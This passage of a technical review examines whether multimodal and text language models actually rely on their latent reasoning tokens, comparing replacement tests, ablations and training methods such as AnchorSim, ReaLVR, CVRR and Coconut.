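Developers often report that accuracy falls when they leave out part of a latent method. Mirage gained 11 points over text-only training in route planning with written reasoning, and LIVR scored almost ten points higher with its full attention mask than without one. Most of these ablations compare models that were trained differently, while the replacement tests change the tokens of a single trained model as it answers.

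Both kinds of result can be correct. Training a model to produce visual vectors may improve how it processes images, and that improvement would remain if the vectors were later replaced or removed. MVH fits this explanation, since its final version keeps its whole lead over ordinary training even without a latent block. Mirage seems to fit it too. In Li, Chen and colleagues' test, it solved 76% of the lakes with pure noise in place of its vectors, while Yang and colleagues reported 72% for ordinary fine-tuning on bare answers, although the two scores come from different evaluations.

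Chen and colleagues reported large losses when they removed parts of IVT-LR's latent steps, but the losses may instead have occurred because the removal disrupted the model, as zeros did with Monet.

### What the tests leave open

The extra computation could still help some models. LVR and LanteRn did about as well or better without latent positions, so any benefit to them is probably small. ILVR needed the positions on V*, and its later version lost 11 points without the block in Guo and colleagues' tests. But removing the positions also changes a format the model learned in training, and none of the experiments separates the harm from that change from the loss of computation. A model trained from the start with empty placeholders would be a fairer comparison.

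Latent positions might also direct attention to the right part of the image. In MVH and ILVR, attention to the image was more concentrated at latent positions than at answer words, most clearly in the late layers. To test whether this matters, Guo and colleagues took questions that the models got wrong without a latent block. They still left the block out, but made the answer words attend to the image in the pattern recorded at the latent positions. This corrected 36% to 47% of the answers.

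Equally concentrated attention on random patches corrected 33% to 42% of the wrong answers, and the difference was within the margin of error for all three versions tested. Because every answer in the sample started out wrong, any disturbance could only improve the score, and guessing again at random among the four options would correct about 25%. Attention to the known target patches corrected 49% to 60%, so attending to the right patches helps, but the experiment doesn't show that latent tokens make the model do this.

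Guo and colleagues tested only versions from the Qwen family, and Viveiros and colleagues tested only models with 3 and 7 billion parameters. None of the four studies tested LIVR, DeepLatent, Scaffolding Minds, or the ReaLVR models based on InternVL3, Gemma-3 and the 235-billion-parameter Qwen3-VL. DeepLatent and Scaffolding Minds are the most important omissions because of their high scores. Replacing a whole block of hidden tokens at once with tokens from another image would be a simple test of whether these models use them.

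## Why are the tokens ignored, and can training change that?

A model can usually answer without its latent visual tokens because the same information is elsewhere in its input, and the usual training objective does not penalise it for ignoring them. The tokens are also poor copies of their targets, so a model that relied on them would often answer incorrectly. Three methods from 2026, AnchorSim, ReaLVR and CVRR, make answers depend more on hidden computation. The gains in accuracy are modest, and the evidence for each method comes from its own developers.

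### Most helper images repeat the input

Viveiros and colleagues trace part of the problem to the training data. LVR, LanteRn and Monet learn mostly from crops of the original image. Compressing a crop into a few vectors removes detail, so a model that has the whole image gains little from the compressed version.

They tested this with LanteRn, after discarding the questions that a much larger model could answer from the text alone. One version received oracle latents during training, and the other received empty placeholders in the same positions, which gave it the same number of steps but no crop. They also trained both versions for the hidden-region test, in which only the oracle latents show the relevant part of the image.

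| Latent tokens at test time | Full image | Region hidden |
|---|---|---|
| Oracle latents | 79% | 75% |
| From an unrelated image | 78% | 61% |
| Noise | 79% | 59% |
| Zeros | 80% | 59% |
| Placeholders, in training as well | 79% | 59% |

When the model had the full image, oracle latent tokens helped no more than placeholders, and wrong ones did no harm. Replacing the oracle tokens lowered the score by 14 to 16 points when the region was hidden. The same design therefore learned to use the tokens once they contained information missing from the input. The experiment tests only whether the model uses the tokens it is given, because no model could generate the contents of a region it cannot see.

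Besides the image patches, the hidden states of the question's tokens also carry visual information. Park, Jung and Kang (2026), in *Reason Through the Latent! Making Latent Visual Reasoning Necessary*, took the hidden states from an intermediate layer of Qwen2.5-VL-7B and passed only some of them to the remaining layers. The model scored 75.9% with the states for both the image and the question, and 75.4% with the question's states alone. When they computed the question's states without the image, the score fell to 35.6%.

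By that layer, the hidden states at the question's words already contain nearly all the visual information the model needs. A latent block comes after the question, so it has to add information that is missing from both those states and the image.

### The loss permits the shortcut

Luo and colleagues blame the training objective. The text loss depends only on the probability of the correct words, so it is equally low whether the model uses the latent tokens or relies only on the image and text. Adding a visual loss makes the tokens resemble a helper image, but still doesn't require the model to use them.

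They express the problem with conditional mutual information, which measures how much one quantity reveals about another when a third is already known. Let $c$ stand for the question, the image and the text so far, $z$ for the latent tokens, and $y$ for what the model writes next. Then

$$I(y; z \mid c) = \mathbb{E}\left[\log_2 \frac{p(y \mid c, z)}{p(y \mid c)}\right].$$

Suppose two latent blocks are equally likely for the same frozen lake. With one, the model gives the move "right" a probability of 0.9 and "down" 0.1, and with the other it gives the reverse. Averaged over both blocks, each move has a probability of 0.5, and the formula gives 0.53 bits. If the model gave "right" a probability of 0.9 with either block, the result would be zero, which is the case Luo and colleagues call collapse.

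Taken literally, the formula gives a mutual information of zero for all of these models, even one that depends entirely on its latent tokens. The models compute these tokens without sampling, so each $c$ has only one possible $z$. The measure becomes informative only when someone varies $z$ while keeping $c$ fixed, for example by swapping in the tokens from another question. Dependence therefore has to be defined by intervention, as in the replacement tests on earlier models.

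The argument holds if $z$ varies in this way, and it also explains why collapse can last. If the output no longer changes with $z$, the gradient of the text loss through $z$ is close to zero, so further training on text gives the model almost no signal for making its tokens more useful.

But this shows only that training can end in collapse. In the experiment with hidden regions, Viveiros and colleagues used the same kinds of text and visual loss, and the model learned to use its tokens. The outcome seems to depend on which solution is easier to learn, and ignoring the tokens is easy when they represent a crop of an image the model can already see. LIVR's temporary attention mask works by removing that easier solution.

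### Useful targets are hard to predict

The obvious remedy is to use helper images that show something new. Viveiros and colleagues built a dataset of rotation puzzles to try this. Each puzzle shows two Tetris-like shapes, A and B, where B is a rotated copy of A. The model must apply the same rotation to a third shape, C, and choose the result from four options. They trained a 3-billion-parameter LanteRn model on 4,000 puzzles and tested it on 400:

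| Latent tokens | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Oracle latents | 86% |
| The model's own | 33% |
| From a random helper image | 30% |
| Noise | 26% |
| Zeros | 25% |
| Placeholders, in training as well | 34% |

Guessing would score 25%. The model clearly uses the oracle latents, since replacing them removes nearly all its ability to solve the puzzles. But its own tokens help no more than placeholders do. With them, it solves about 12 more puzzles than with tokens from a random helper image, a difference that could be due to chance.

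The published sample puzzle helps explain both results. Its text gives the rotation as 270 degrees clockwise, so the model doesn't have to work it out by comparing A with B. The helper image appears to be shape C after that rotation, which is the correct option. A model given the oracle latents only has to match a picture of the answer to one of four choices. To produce those latents itself, it has to solve the puzzle first, and the score with placeholders suggests that this small model had barely learned to do that.

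Latent tokens are more likely to help if they show an intermediate step that the model can predict. A crop is easy to predict but adds nothing, and a picture of the finished answer has all the information needed but is as hard to predict as the answer itself. For a rotation of 270 degrees, the first block of tokens could show the shape after 90 degrees and the next after 180. The rotation experiment did not test intermediate steps like these.

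The generated vectors were poor matches for their targets on the crop data too. Viveiros and colleagues widened their matching test on Visual CoT from the closest oracle latent to the ten closest. Even then, the correct one was among them for only 10% of questions with LVR and 6% to 7% with the other models, compared with 3.3% by chance. On the rotation puzzles, the figure was 2.2%, slightly below chance. In at least 99% of comparisons on both datasets, a model's tokens were closer to those it had generated for an unrelated question than to their own target.

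The visual loss may encourage this collapse. If a model cannot tell which of several targets is correct, it can minimise its expected squared error by predicting their average. Suppose the target is equally likely to be (2, 0) or (0, 2). Predicting either one gives a squared error of 0 half the time and 8 the other half, for an average of 4. Predicting (1, 1) always gives an error of 2, even though it matches neither target and doesn't indicate which is correct. The average cosine loss is also lower for (1, 1) than for either target.

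If a large set of vectors of equal length has an average pairwise cosine similarity of $s$, each vector has a similarity of about $\sqrt{s}$ to their mean. For the targets in the rotation puzzles, $s$ is 0.90, so one fixed vector, their mean, would have a similarity of about 0.95 to each target without encoding any particular shape.

For LVR's targets on Visual CoT, $s$ is 0.22, so a fixed vector would reach a similarity of about 0.47. LVR's own predictions reached 0.43 to 0.50. These figures aren't fully comparable, because one uses whole blocks and the other single positions, but they suggest that LVR may match its targets about as well as a vector that ignores the image.

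Xiao and colleagues found another sign of collapse in LVR. On BLINK, four directions accounted for 90% of the variation among its latent tokens, compared with 428 for the visual embeddings. The collapse was less extreme on Visual CoT, where the numbers were 51 and 404.

### AnchorSim penalises identical predictions

Luo and colleagues designed AnchorSim to make it costly for the model to ignore its latent tokens. They start from a Qwen2.5-VL-7B model trained in the same way as Mirage, with eight latent tokens per block. In an additional stage of training, the model predicts each piece of text twice, once normally and once without access to the earlier latent tokens. The loss pushes these two predictions apart. For each word, it is

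$$\mathrm{JSD}\left(\pi_T(\cdot \mid C, a),\, \pi_S(\cdot \mid C)\right) - \lambda\,\mathrm{JSD}\left(\pi_S(\cdot \mid C),\, \mathrm{sg}[\pi_S(\cdot \mid \tilde C)]\right).$$

$\pi_S$ is the prediction of the student, the model being trained. $C$ is the full context, and $\tilde C$ is the same context without the latent tokens. JSD, the Jensen–Shannon divergence, measures the difference between two sets of probabilities. It is 0 if they are identical and 1 bit if they do not overlap. The operator sg stops the gradient, so training cannot lower the loss by directly making the prediction without latent tokens worse. $\lambda$ sets the weight of the second term.

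That term alone would reward any difference, whether helpful or not. If the model without latent tokens gives "right" and "down" a probability of 0.5 each, changing these probabilities to 0.9 and 0.1 produces a divergence of about 0.15 bits. Changing them to 0.1 and 0.9 produces the same divergence, even if the correct move is "right".

The first term provides the correction by pulling the student towards a teacher, $\pi_T$, which receives the same latent tokens but also has the correct answer, $a$, in its prompt. The teacher is a slowly moving average of the student, as in ILVR.

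The paper is inconsistent about what the second prediction leaves out. In the introduction, the method hides both the visual inputs and the latent tokens, but in the formal definition it hides only the latent tokens. If the image were hidden too, the model could make the two predictions differ by using the image while still ignoring the latent tokens.

Luo and colleagues measured how much AnchorSim depends on its latent tokens by repeating the test in which a model rewrites everything after an altered first block. The alteration changed 29% to 37% of its final answers, compared with 15% to 17% before the additional training. Its accuracy fell by up to nine points from 60%, whereas the earlier model's stayed at 52% or above. Altering the written reasoning changed a similar number of answers in both models. AnchorSim therefore depends more on its latent tokens than the earlier model did, although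 about two-thirds of its answers stayed the same when those tokens were altered.

Accuracy also rose, to an average of 62.4% for AnchorSim over nine benchmarks, compared with 59.7% before the additional stage and 48.9% for the untrained model. The paper emphasises the total gain of 13.5 points, but 10.8 of those came from the initial training. Most of that earlier gain came from two tests whose training data the model had seen, including the frozen lake, where accuracy rose from 9.3% to 74.8%.

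The 2.7-point gain from the additional stage is a better measure of AnchorSim's effect. On the lake, accuracy rose from 74.8% to 78.0%, or about 13 more maps out of 400. The largest improvement was on questions about depth and distance, where accuracy rose from 77.3% to 86.4%.

An ablation gives some evidence that the anchoring term is responsible. Adding it to the teacher term raised V* accuracy by 4.2 points, to the full model's 82.7%. The teacher term alone must therefore have given about 78.5%, slightly below the 79.1% scored before the additional stage. So the anchoring term accounts for the whole V* gain, though that gain is only about seven questions.

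Damaging AnchorSim's tokens lowered its accuracy to roughly that of the earlier model, which fits this too. But a model that has learned to rely on its tokens may also do worse when they are misleading, so the drop in accuracy could be larger than the benefit the tokens provide. Luo and colleagues do not compare AnchorSim with a text-only model trained on the same data, so their results suggest that it is better than a latent model that ignores its tokens, but not that it is better than a model without them.

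### ReaLVR contrasts relevant and mismatched evidence

AnchorSim places no requirement on what the tokens contain, whereas Xiao and colleagues start from the content. To see whether LVR's tokens record the details that matter, they edited images by changing an object's colour or shape, removing an object, or swapping two objects' positions. They made 512 image pairs for each kind of edit and kept the question the same within each pair.

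The correct answer changed in 81% to 86% of the pairs, but LVR changed its answer in only 6% to 13%. Its latent tokens barely changed, with an average cosine distance below 0.0005 between the original and edited images. However, the tokens cannot fully explain the unchanged answers, because LVR also had direct access to the edited image.

During reinforcement learning, ReaLVR adds a loss on latent tokens that the current model generates for itself. For each question, the training program averages the visual embeddings of the relevant region to form a positive target, $p^+$. It forms 16 negative targets, $p^-$, in the same way from other questions. The loss compares each latent token $z_t$ with both:

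$$g_t = \cos(z_t, p^+) - \max_{p^-}\cos(z_t, p^-), \qquad \ell = \sum_{t=1}^{K} w_t \max(0,\, 0.5 - g_t).$$

Suppose a token has a similarity of 0.6 to the relevant region and 0.4 to the closest negative target. The difference, $g_t$, is 0.2, which is 0.3 short of the required margin. A token that was identical for every question could not reach the margin, because it would usually be closer to one of the 16 negatives than to its own target. This loss therefore penalises collapse directly, unlike the visual losses in Mirage and LVR.

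The weight $w_t$ depends on how much attention each latent token receives. The program adds the correct answer after the latent block, then does the same with wrong answers sampled from the model. Latent tokens that receive more attention with the correct answer than with the wrong ones get a larger weight, and every token keeps a small minimum weight. The gradient does not pass through the weights. If it did, the model could lower its loss by attending less to poor tokens instead of improving them.

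Xiao and colleagues removed these parts one at a time. ReaLVR's average lead over LVR on five benchmarks fell from 3.3 points to 1.7 without the negative targets, and to 2.0 with equal weights for all tokens. About half of the gain remains when the loss only pulls tokens towards the relevant region.

The image edits moved ReaLVR's tokens an average distance of 0.13 to 0.34, much further than LVR's. In the four worked examples, ReaLVR also changed its answer correctly, while LVR did not. To test whether the answers depend on the tokens, Xiao and colleagues replaced the eight tokens that received the most attention, which is a whole standard block. This lowered the probability of the correct answer from 0.70 to 0.59 for ReaLVR, but by only 0.04 for LVR.

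Skipping the latent block altogether lowered ReaLVR's average accuracy by 3.0 points over four benchmarks. At first sight, this nearly matches the gain over LVR, but the individual benchmarks do not fit so neatly:

| Benchmark | Gain over LVR | Loss with no latent tokens | Loss with two tokens instead of eight |
|---|---|---|---|
| HRBench8K | 2.2 | 3.0 | 2.0 |
| MMVP | 7.8 | 0.7 | 1.0 |
| BLINK | 2.2 | 4.0 | 0.0 |
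| MME-RealWorld | 2.1 | 4.4 | −1.9 |

(The figures are percentage points, and a negative loss is a gain. Xiao and colleagues measured the losses on a fixed subset of the questions, so they are not exactly comparable with the gains.)

ReaLVR's largest improvement was on MMVP, yet it kept almost all of its accuracy there without generating any latent tokens. Most of that improvement must therefore come from changes training made to the rest of the model. On the other three benchmarks, skipping the tokens lowered accuracy by more than ReaLVR had gained over LVR. Some of that loss may come from breaking a format the model had learned, which would also explain why two tokens are often enough.

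ReaLVR's targets still come from the input image, so they add no new information. Its loss doesn't require the answer to depend on the tokens. When answering, the model attended about twice as much to the relevant region as to background areas of the same size, but this was equally true when the answer was wrong.

GLaQ (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) also aims to ground latent queries in visual evidence. With either method, a token may contain the right evidence and still have no effect on the answer, so the token's content and its effect need separate tests.

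### CVRR closes the other routes

CVRR, short for Causal Visual Recurrent Reasoning, takes the most direct approach. It removes every other source of visual information before the model answers. Park and colleagues built it on Qwen2.5-VL-7B, where it works as follows:

1. The first 20 layers process the image and the question as usual.
2. The next layer runs once. Its output at the positions of the question's words, $h_1$, becomes the starting state, and its output at the image positions, $v$, is saved.
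3. The same layer, with a small trained addition, runs three more times. Each time it combines the latest question state with the same saved image states.
4. The model discards everything that it computed from the image except the final question state, $h_4$. The remaining layers answer from that state, together with stored vectors from a separate pass over the text alone.

Each repetition moves the question state part of the way towards the layer's new output:

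$$h_t = (1-\beta)\,h_{t-1} + \beta f(h_{t-1}, v).$$

Park and colleagues chose the starting layer by swapping image states between pairs of examples that had the same question but different answers. The swap strongly affected the answer up to about layer 20, and its effect declined after that, which suggests that the question's states already contained the necessary image information. Training updates only the small addition to the repeated layer, and the loss is computed only on the words of the answer.

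CVRR refines the states of words already in the sequence rather than adding new positions, so it is closer to a looped transformer than to the usual methods that generate latent visual tokens. It also avoids a difficult learning problem. Methods that create new tokens have to learn to put visual information into them, whereas $h_1$ already contains most of that information.

The image can affect the answer only through the final question state, so the answer has to depend on that state. When Park and colleagues replaced it with the state from an example with a different answer, accuracy on V* fell from 81.2% to 14.0%. When they replaced it with noise, accuracy fell to 35.6%, the same as for the earlier model that received no visual information.

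They also swapped states between two MMVP images with the same question, and accuracy fell from 73.3% to 26.7%. The two figures add up to 100%, as expected if the images have opposite answers. After the swap, the remaining layers receive exactly the input they would have received for the other image, so the model must give that image's answer. The test confirms that the other routes are closed, but its result was almost certain in advance.

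Accuracy is a more open question, since closing the usual routes could easily have damaged the model:

| Model | V* | MMVP pairs | BLINK | MME-RealWorld-Lite |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 79.6% | 47.3% | 55.0% | 50.8% |
| Ordinary fine-tuning | 80.6% | 52.0% | 53.0% | 44.7% |
| CVRR | 81.2% | 52.7% | 55.2% | 46.7% |
| Best of six other latent methods, other routes closed | 39.8% | 2.7% | 38.8% | 33.1% |

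(An MMVP pair counts as correct only if the model answers the question correctly for both images.)

CVRR kept the model's visual ability while making it depend completely on the hidden state, but this dependence brought little extra accuracy over ordinary fine-tuning with the same data. CVRR answered one more V* question and one more MMVP pair correctly, and scored about two points higher on each of the other benchmarks. On MME-RealWorld-Lite, it still scored four points lower than the untrained model.

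The repeated steps do seem to use the image. When Park and colleagues retrained CVRR without access to the saved image states during those steps, accuracy fell by 12 points on V* and by almost 35 points on MMVP pairs. In another test, they combined the question state from one image with the saved image states from another. Correct image states helped repair a wrong question state, and incorrect image states damaged a correct question state. Both effects nearly disappeared when they blocked attention between the question and the image.

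It is less clear how much the repetition itself adds. With no repeated steps, CVRR solved 22.7% of the MMVP pairs. One repetition raised this to 50.7%. Two more raised it to 52.7% and gave five more correct answers on V*. But the version without repetition also has no trained parts, so the large gain at the first repetition could come from training the model to work with the altered layout.

The main comparisons for CVRR, AnchorSim and ReaLVR each leave out the other two methods. It would be useful for another group to run the same replacement tests on all three, alongside an ordinary fine-tuned model for each training set.

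### Could the information be there but unused?

In *Visual Latents Know More Than They Say*, Zhang, Tao and colleagues (2026) propose instead that the tokens do contain useful visual information, but the model suppresses it at inference. If they are right, researchers should focus more on how models use their latent tokens and less on producing better ones.

Results from the other groups give this account only limited support. Xiao and colleagues report that a simple classifier could identify a question's BLINK task from LVR's average latent token with 99.9% accuracy, so the tokens do carry some information. But the hidden state just before the latent block was equally informative, and the wording of the question usually reveals the task. The classifier's accuracy therefore doesn't show that the tokens contain anything about the particular image, and editing the image hardly changed them.

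The rotation puzzle results are harder to reconcile with silencing. LanteRn scored 86% when given the oracle latents, so it could use latent tokens to reach the answer. It failed with its own tokens, which matched their targets no better than chance.

If the information is present but ignored, closing the other routes should also help. But the six latent methods that Park and colleagues retrained this way scored between 35.6% and 39.8% on V*, little or no better than a model without visual information. They may have failed because the new layout differed too much from what they had learned before. Latent tokens can learn to carry visual information with suitable training, as LIVR's did while its mask was in place.

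AnchorSim's results fit either explanation. An extra training stage roughly doubled the share of answers that changed with the latent block, but it could have improved the tokens, the way the model reads them, or both. Researchers could separate these possibilities by freezing the part of the process that generates the tokens and training only the part that reads them. If the model then became more accurate with its own tokens than with tokens from other questions, the information must already have been in the tokens.

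## How does this compare with latent reasoning in text models?

Text models can also make no use of their latent tokens, depending on the task. When researchers remove the tokens, one kind of small text model loses most of its accuracy on arithmetic problems with several dependent steps, but almost none on logic puzzles.

### Coconut and its staged training

The latent loop in most visual methods comes from Coconut (Chain of Continuous Thought), which Hao, Sukhbaatar and colleagues (2024), in *Training Large Language Models to Reason in a Continuous Latent Space*, introduced for models that handle only text. Training starts with written solutions, and the model first learns to write every step. Latent tokens then replace the first step, later the first two, and so on until no written steps remain. At stage $k$, the loss covers only the remaining text:

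$$\mathcal{L}^{(k)} = -\log p_\theta(s_{k+1}, \dots, s_M, y \mid x, z_1, \dots, z_{kc}).$$

Here $x$ is the question, $s_i$ is the $i$-th of $M$ written steps, $y$ is the answer, and $c$ is the number of latent tokens that replace each step.

Suppose a shop has 3 boxes of 12 pens, sells 9 pens and packs the rest in bags of 3. The written steps are 3 × 12 = 36, 36 − 9 = 27 and 27 ÷ 3 = 9. In the first latent stage, two latent tokens replace "3 × 12 = 36", and the model must continue with "36 − 9 = 27". To do this reliably, it has to compute 36 somewhere, but the loss doesn't require the latent tokens to encode the missing step. IVT-LR later applied the same staged replacement to questions about images.

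Hao and colleagues used GPT-2, a model from 2019, so their scores are now mainly of historical interest. They tested it on GSM8K, a set of primary-school word problems, and on ProsQA, where the model must follow a chain of statements about invented categories. Their control experiments matter more than the headline scores:

| Training | GSM8K | ProsQA |
|---|---|---|
| Answers only | 16.5% | 76.7% |
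| Answers only, with pause tokens | 16.4% | 75.9% |
| Coconut's loop without the stages | 14.4% | 76.1% |
| Stages without latent tokens | 21.6% | 95.5% |
| Stages with pause tokens | 24.1% | 96.6% |
| Coconut | 34.1% | 97.0% |
| Written reasoning | 42.9% | 77.5% |

On ProsQA, Coconut beat written reasoning by almost 20 points and generated fewer than a third as many tokens. But a model trained in the same stages without latent tokens did nearly as well, so most of the improvement came from gradually removing the written steps during training. On GSM8K, Coconut scored 12.5 points higher than the model without latent tokens, but still lower than written reasoning.

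The loop did not help when Hao and colleagues trained it directly on answers. In LIVR and Mull-Tokens, which work with images, extra positions likewise helped only after training had put useful information into them.

### Can one vector hold several paths?

Writing out a step commits a model to it, but Hao and colleagues argue that a latent token can represent several possible next steps at once. To test this, they stopped the latent reasoning early, made the model continue in words, and measured the probability of each category it might name next.

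In one puzzle, the model had to choose among four categories that include a character called Alex. At the first step, it gave the highest probability, 0.33, to "lempus". At the second, it gave 0.87 to "rorpus", which is reached through "grimpus", another of the four, so it had not settled on "lempus" at the first step. Hao and colleagues compare this to breadth-first search, which examines all the branches at one level before going deeper.

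An ordinary model that is unsure of its next word also spreads its probability over several options, so a control is needed to interpret the pattern. In *Observable Patterns Are Not Explanations*, Aswal, Ferraz and colleagues (2026) trained a GPT-2 model through Coconut's stages but replaced the hidden states that Coconut feeds back with learned placeholders. The model showed the same pattern, with probability gradually concentrating on the correct branch. When they kept the feedback loop but mixed up the order of the stages, the pattern reversed.

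The apparent search therefore seems to depend more on the training schedule than on the loop. One vector could still represent several paths, and Hao and colleagues cite later theoretical work on how. But the probabilities from ProsQA are poor evidence that Coconut solves the puzzles this way.

### Pause tokens and the depth of a calculation

The placeholders in these controls are pause tokens, which have no content of their own but give a model extra computation. Hao and colleagues describe two earlier studies of such tokens. In 2023, Goyal and colleagues inserted learned pause tokens during a model's initial training, which improved its performance on a variety of tasks. In 2024, Pfau and colleagues used filler such as a row of dots and found that it worked well on problems whose parts can be solved in parallel.

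Pause tokens add width to a calculation but no depth. In a 12-layer model, six pause tokens provide six more places to work, but no chain of calculations can be longer than 12 layers before the answer begins. Latent tokens do add depth, as written reasoning does. Each latent token passes the final result of one run of the model to the start of the next, so six of them link seven runs into a chain of up to 84 layers.

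This distinction fits the GSM8K scores. Pause tokens added 2.5 points to the staged training, and replacing them with fed-back hidden states added another 10 points. In the pen problem, the model must compute 36 before it can compute 27, and extra width does not remove that dependence. By contrast, in Li, Chen and colleagues' experiment on Monet's data, a single placeholder did about as well as the latent vectors. Most of those questions are about something visible in a crop, which may not require a long chain of steps.

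### What changes when there is an image

A vision encoder can turn a helper image directly into target vectors, but a written step is a series of words that no single vector obviously represents. *Capabilities and Fundamental Limits of Latent Chain-of-Thought* (2026) describes direct supervision of Coconut's hidden states as infeasible and says this is why its training is staged. That is too strong as a general claim about text models, because another text method, CODI, compresses written reasoning into latent tokens through self-distillation, in which a model learns from its own behaviour when it reasons in words. Monet's teacher plays a similar role for images.

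Ready-made visual targets are convenient, but they make it easy to train on crops that repeat the input. By contrast, the steps that Coconut removes usually contain results that the question does not state, such as the 36 pens.

A visual model also has more ways to answer without using its latent tokens. Like a text model, it can attend to the question, but it can also attend to the image and, in methods such as Monet, to the sentences it has written around the latent block.

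A model can still need the tokens even when it has access to the input. The pen problem contains every number the model needs, but the model still has to combine them in order. A question about the colour of a bag, however, may take only one successful search of the image. The additional route probably harms latent reasoning most on perception questions like this.

### Do text models need their latent tokens?

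In *Do Latent Tokens Think?*, Zhang, Tang and colleagues (2025) trained four models with 7 or 8 billion parameters to use Coconut's method, with five latent tokens each. They swapped the latent tokens between questions from MMLU, a multiple-choice test of academic knowledge. Accuracy changed by at most 3.4 points, and 8% to 23% of answers changed. When the same models reasoned in words, swapping the written reasoning lowered accuracy by 19 to 50 points.

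Swapping the text is more disruptive than swapping the latent tokens, because written reasoning often ends by stating an answer, which the model can copy. Two of the models scored about 24% and 25% after the text swap, as expected if they were copying an unrelated option letter. Zhang and colleagues had also fine-tuned the models on logic puzzles, so the models may never have learned to produce latent tokens that help with MMLU. Many MMLU questions depend on recalling a fact, so intermediate steps can add little. The experiment shows that these models don't need the right latent tokens on MMLU, but it is weaker evidence about problems that require several steps.

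Aswal and colleagues compared the two kinds of task directly by removing the latent tokens from trained GPT-2 models. They used ProsQA for logic and GSM8K for arithmetic:

| Model | Logic | Logic, tokens removed | Arithmetic | Arithmetic, tokens removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coconut | 98.0% | 97.8% | 35.7% | 7.7% |
| Coconut with mixed stages | 96.0% | 91.8% | 30.8% | 39.1% |
| Stages with pause tokens | 95.4% | 95.6% | 26.4% | 21.4% |
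| CODI | 80.0% | 80.0% | 41.8% | 25.6% |

Coconut's accuracy fell 28 points on arithmetic, to 7.7%, and hardly fell on logic. Some of the arithmetic loss probably comes from disrupting the format the model was trained on, because 7.7% is well below the 16.5% that GPT-2 reached when Hao and colleagues trained it on answers alone.

The version with mixed stages became more accurate without its latent tokens. Throughout training, it sometimes returned to other stages, including the one with fully written solutions, so it may have gone back to reasoning in words when the latent tokens were removed. Its accuracy without them, 39.1%, is close to the 41.9% that Aswal and colleagues measured for written reasoning.

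A second experiment avoids much of the problem with format. Aswal and colleagues ran a model on one problem, recorded its internal states, and inserted some of them while the model worked on another problem with a different answer. On arithmetic, inserting the states from all the latent positions moved the output strongly towards the first problem's answer, for both versions of Coconut and for CODI. On logic, inserting them had no such effect. The latent tokens therefore seem to carry information about the particular problem when the task is arithmetic.

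On logic, the best prediction of each latent vector from standard Coconut was usually a copy of the previous vector, much like the nearly repeating tokens in LVR, but on arithmetic the vectors kept changing from step to step.

Even the logic tokens could affect the answer when Aswal and colleagues amplified part of them strongly enough. They found the directions in which a small change would most affect the loss, then multiplied each vector's component along those directions by up to 100. This changed some answers, and did so more often than amplifying random directions. A token can therefore influence an answer even if the model doesn't need it in normal use.

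### How important are the early vectors?

Chang, Bai and colleagues (2026), in *Unlocking the Black Box of Latent Reasoning*, are more positive about latent tokens. They studied models of up to 8 billion parameters and concluded that early latent vectors are "critical causal hubs". Their figures suggest a smaller role:

| Change | Answers that changed |
|---|---|
| Remove all latent vectors | 10.7% |
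| Keep only the first | 8.7% |
| Turn an early vector towards the answer | 21.5% |
| Adjust an early vector to favour the correct answer | 24.1% |
| Insert the latent vectors from another problem | 2.5% |
| Insert the written reasoning from another problem | 95.0% |

Nearly nine out of ten answers stayed the same without any latent vectors. Keeping the first vector prevented only about a fifth of the changes, so that vector does not account for most of the effect.

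The deliberate adjustments had a larger effect, but where they moved the vector depended on information about the correct answer. Like the amplification experiment, they show that the model responds to certain changes in its latent tokens, but not that the vectors it normally produces make much difference. The swap is closer to normal use, and it changed one answer in 40.

It is unclear why removal mattered so much less here than in Aswal and colleagues' arithmetic test. Larger models may be able to do more of the calculation in a single pass and so depend less on the latent tokens.

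### Why the task matters

A model needs latent tokens only if it cannot get the same result without them. A model trained through the stages can answer most ProsQA questions with no latent tokens, even though the questions appear to need several steps. Hao and colleagues suggest that computational capacity may not be the limit on their logic tasks. On GSM8K, by contrast, one calculation often depends on the result of another, and a small model with 12 layers soon runs out of layers to do them in sequence.

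By this reasoning, visual latent tokens should matter more for planning a route than for naming a colour. Mirage doesn't fit this prediction well, because it solved about as many frozen-lake puzzles when noise replaced its latent tokens. This may be because the model can plan while it answers. When it writes "right, down, down, down", it receives each move as input before choosing the next. The answer to a word problem is usually a single number, so the model can do far less computation after the latent block ends.

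### Turning written reasoning into a picture

Some methods combine the two approaches by rendering written reasoning as an image. This gives a text problem ready-made visual targets, which Coconut lacks. *Render-of-Thought* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026) prints each solution as a single line of black text, 32 pixels high, on a white background. A frozen vision encoder then converts the image into a sequence of vectors from left to right.

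In the first of two training stages, the language model stays frozen while a small added network learns to turn the model's hidden states into the encoder's vectors. In the second, that network stays frozen, and the language model learns to generate the latent tokens and then the answer, with no visual loss. At test time, the model uses no rendered text and produces a fixed number of latent tokens.

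These are the results for Qwen3-VL-4B with 32 latent tokens. GSM8K-Aug is based on GSM8K, GSM-Hard uses much larger numbers, and the other two sets contain simpler word problems:

| Test | Bare answers | Render-of-Thought | Written reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K-Aug | 26.2% | 37.8% | 81.2% |
| GSM-Hard | 9.5% | 14.1% | 53.4% |
| SVAMP | 70.0% | 72.7% | 84.3% |
| MultiArith | 85.6% | 97.2% | 98.3% |
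| Average | 47.8% | 55.4% | 79.3% |

Written reasoning took about 108 tokens on average, and Render-of-Thought used less than a third as many. On GSM-Hard, it cut the time per problem from 8.55 seconds to 1.84. But it recovered only about a quarter of the accuracy that written reasoning adds over answering directly, and it came close to the accuracy of written reasoning only on MultiArith, the easiest set.

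Wang and colleagues also report that it beats latent methods for text, including Coconut, which averaged 31.6% on the same four tests. That comparison is doubtful. Their version of Coconut, built on a 4-billion-parameter model from 2025, scored 16.9% on GSM8K-Aug, half the score Hao and colleagues got on GSM8K with GPT-2. Their version of CODI scored 7.3%, while Aswal and colleagues got 41.8% with GPT-2. The data and prompts may differ, but much newer models should not do so much worse.

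*OneLatent* (Lv, Sun and colleagues, 2026) compresses the solution further, into a single latent token. It renders the solution on a square canvas and passes the image through DeepSeek-OCR, a model that reads text in images. The final hidden state becomes the target for the latent token. Across five tests, this reduced the average output from 74.6 tokens to 6.8 and lowered accuracy by 2.2 points compared with written reasoning.

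One vector seems like very little space for a whole solution, and the choice of tests helps explain the result. Two of the five tests are logic sets, ProsQA and the similar ProntoQA, and Lv and colleagues say the losses are concentrated in arithmetic. OneLatent scored 97.8% on a version of ProsQA with longer solutions and 99.8% on a similar version of ProntoQA. On the original sets, Hao and colleagues' GPT-2 reached 95.5% and 99.9% after staged training with no latent token. High scores on these puzzles therefore don't show that OneLatent's token contains the solution.

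### When positions matter but contents do not

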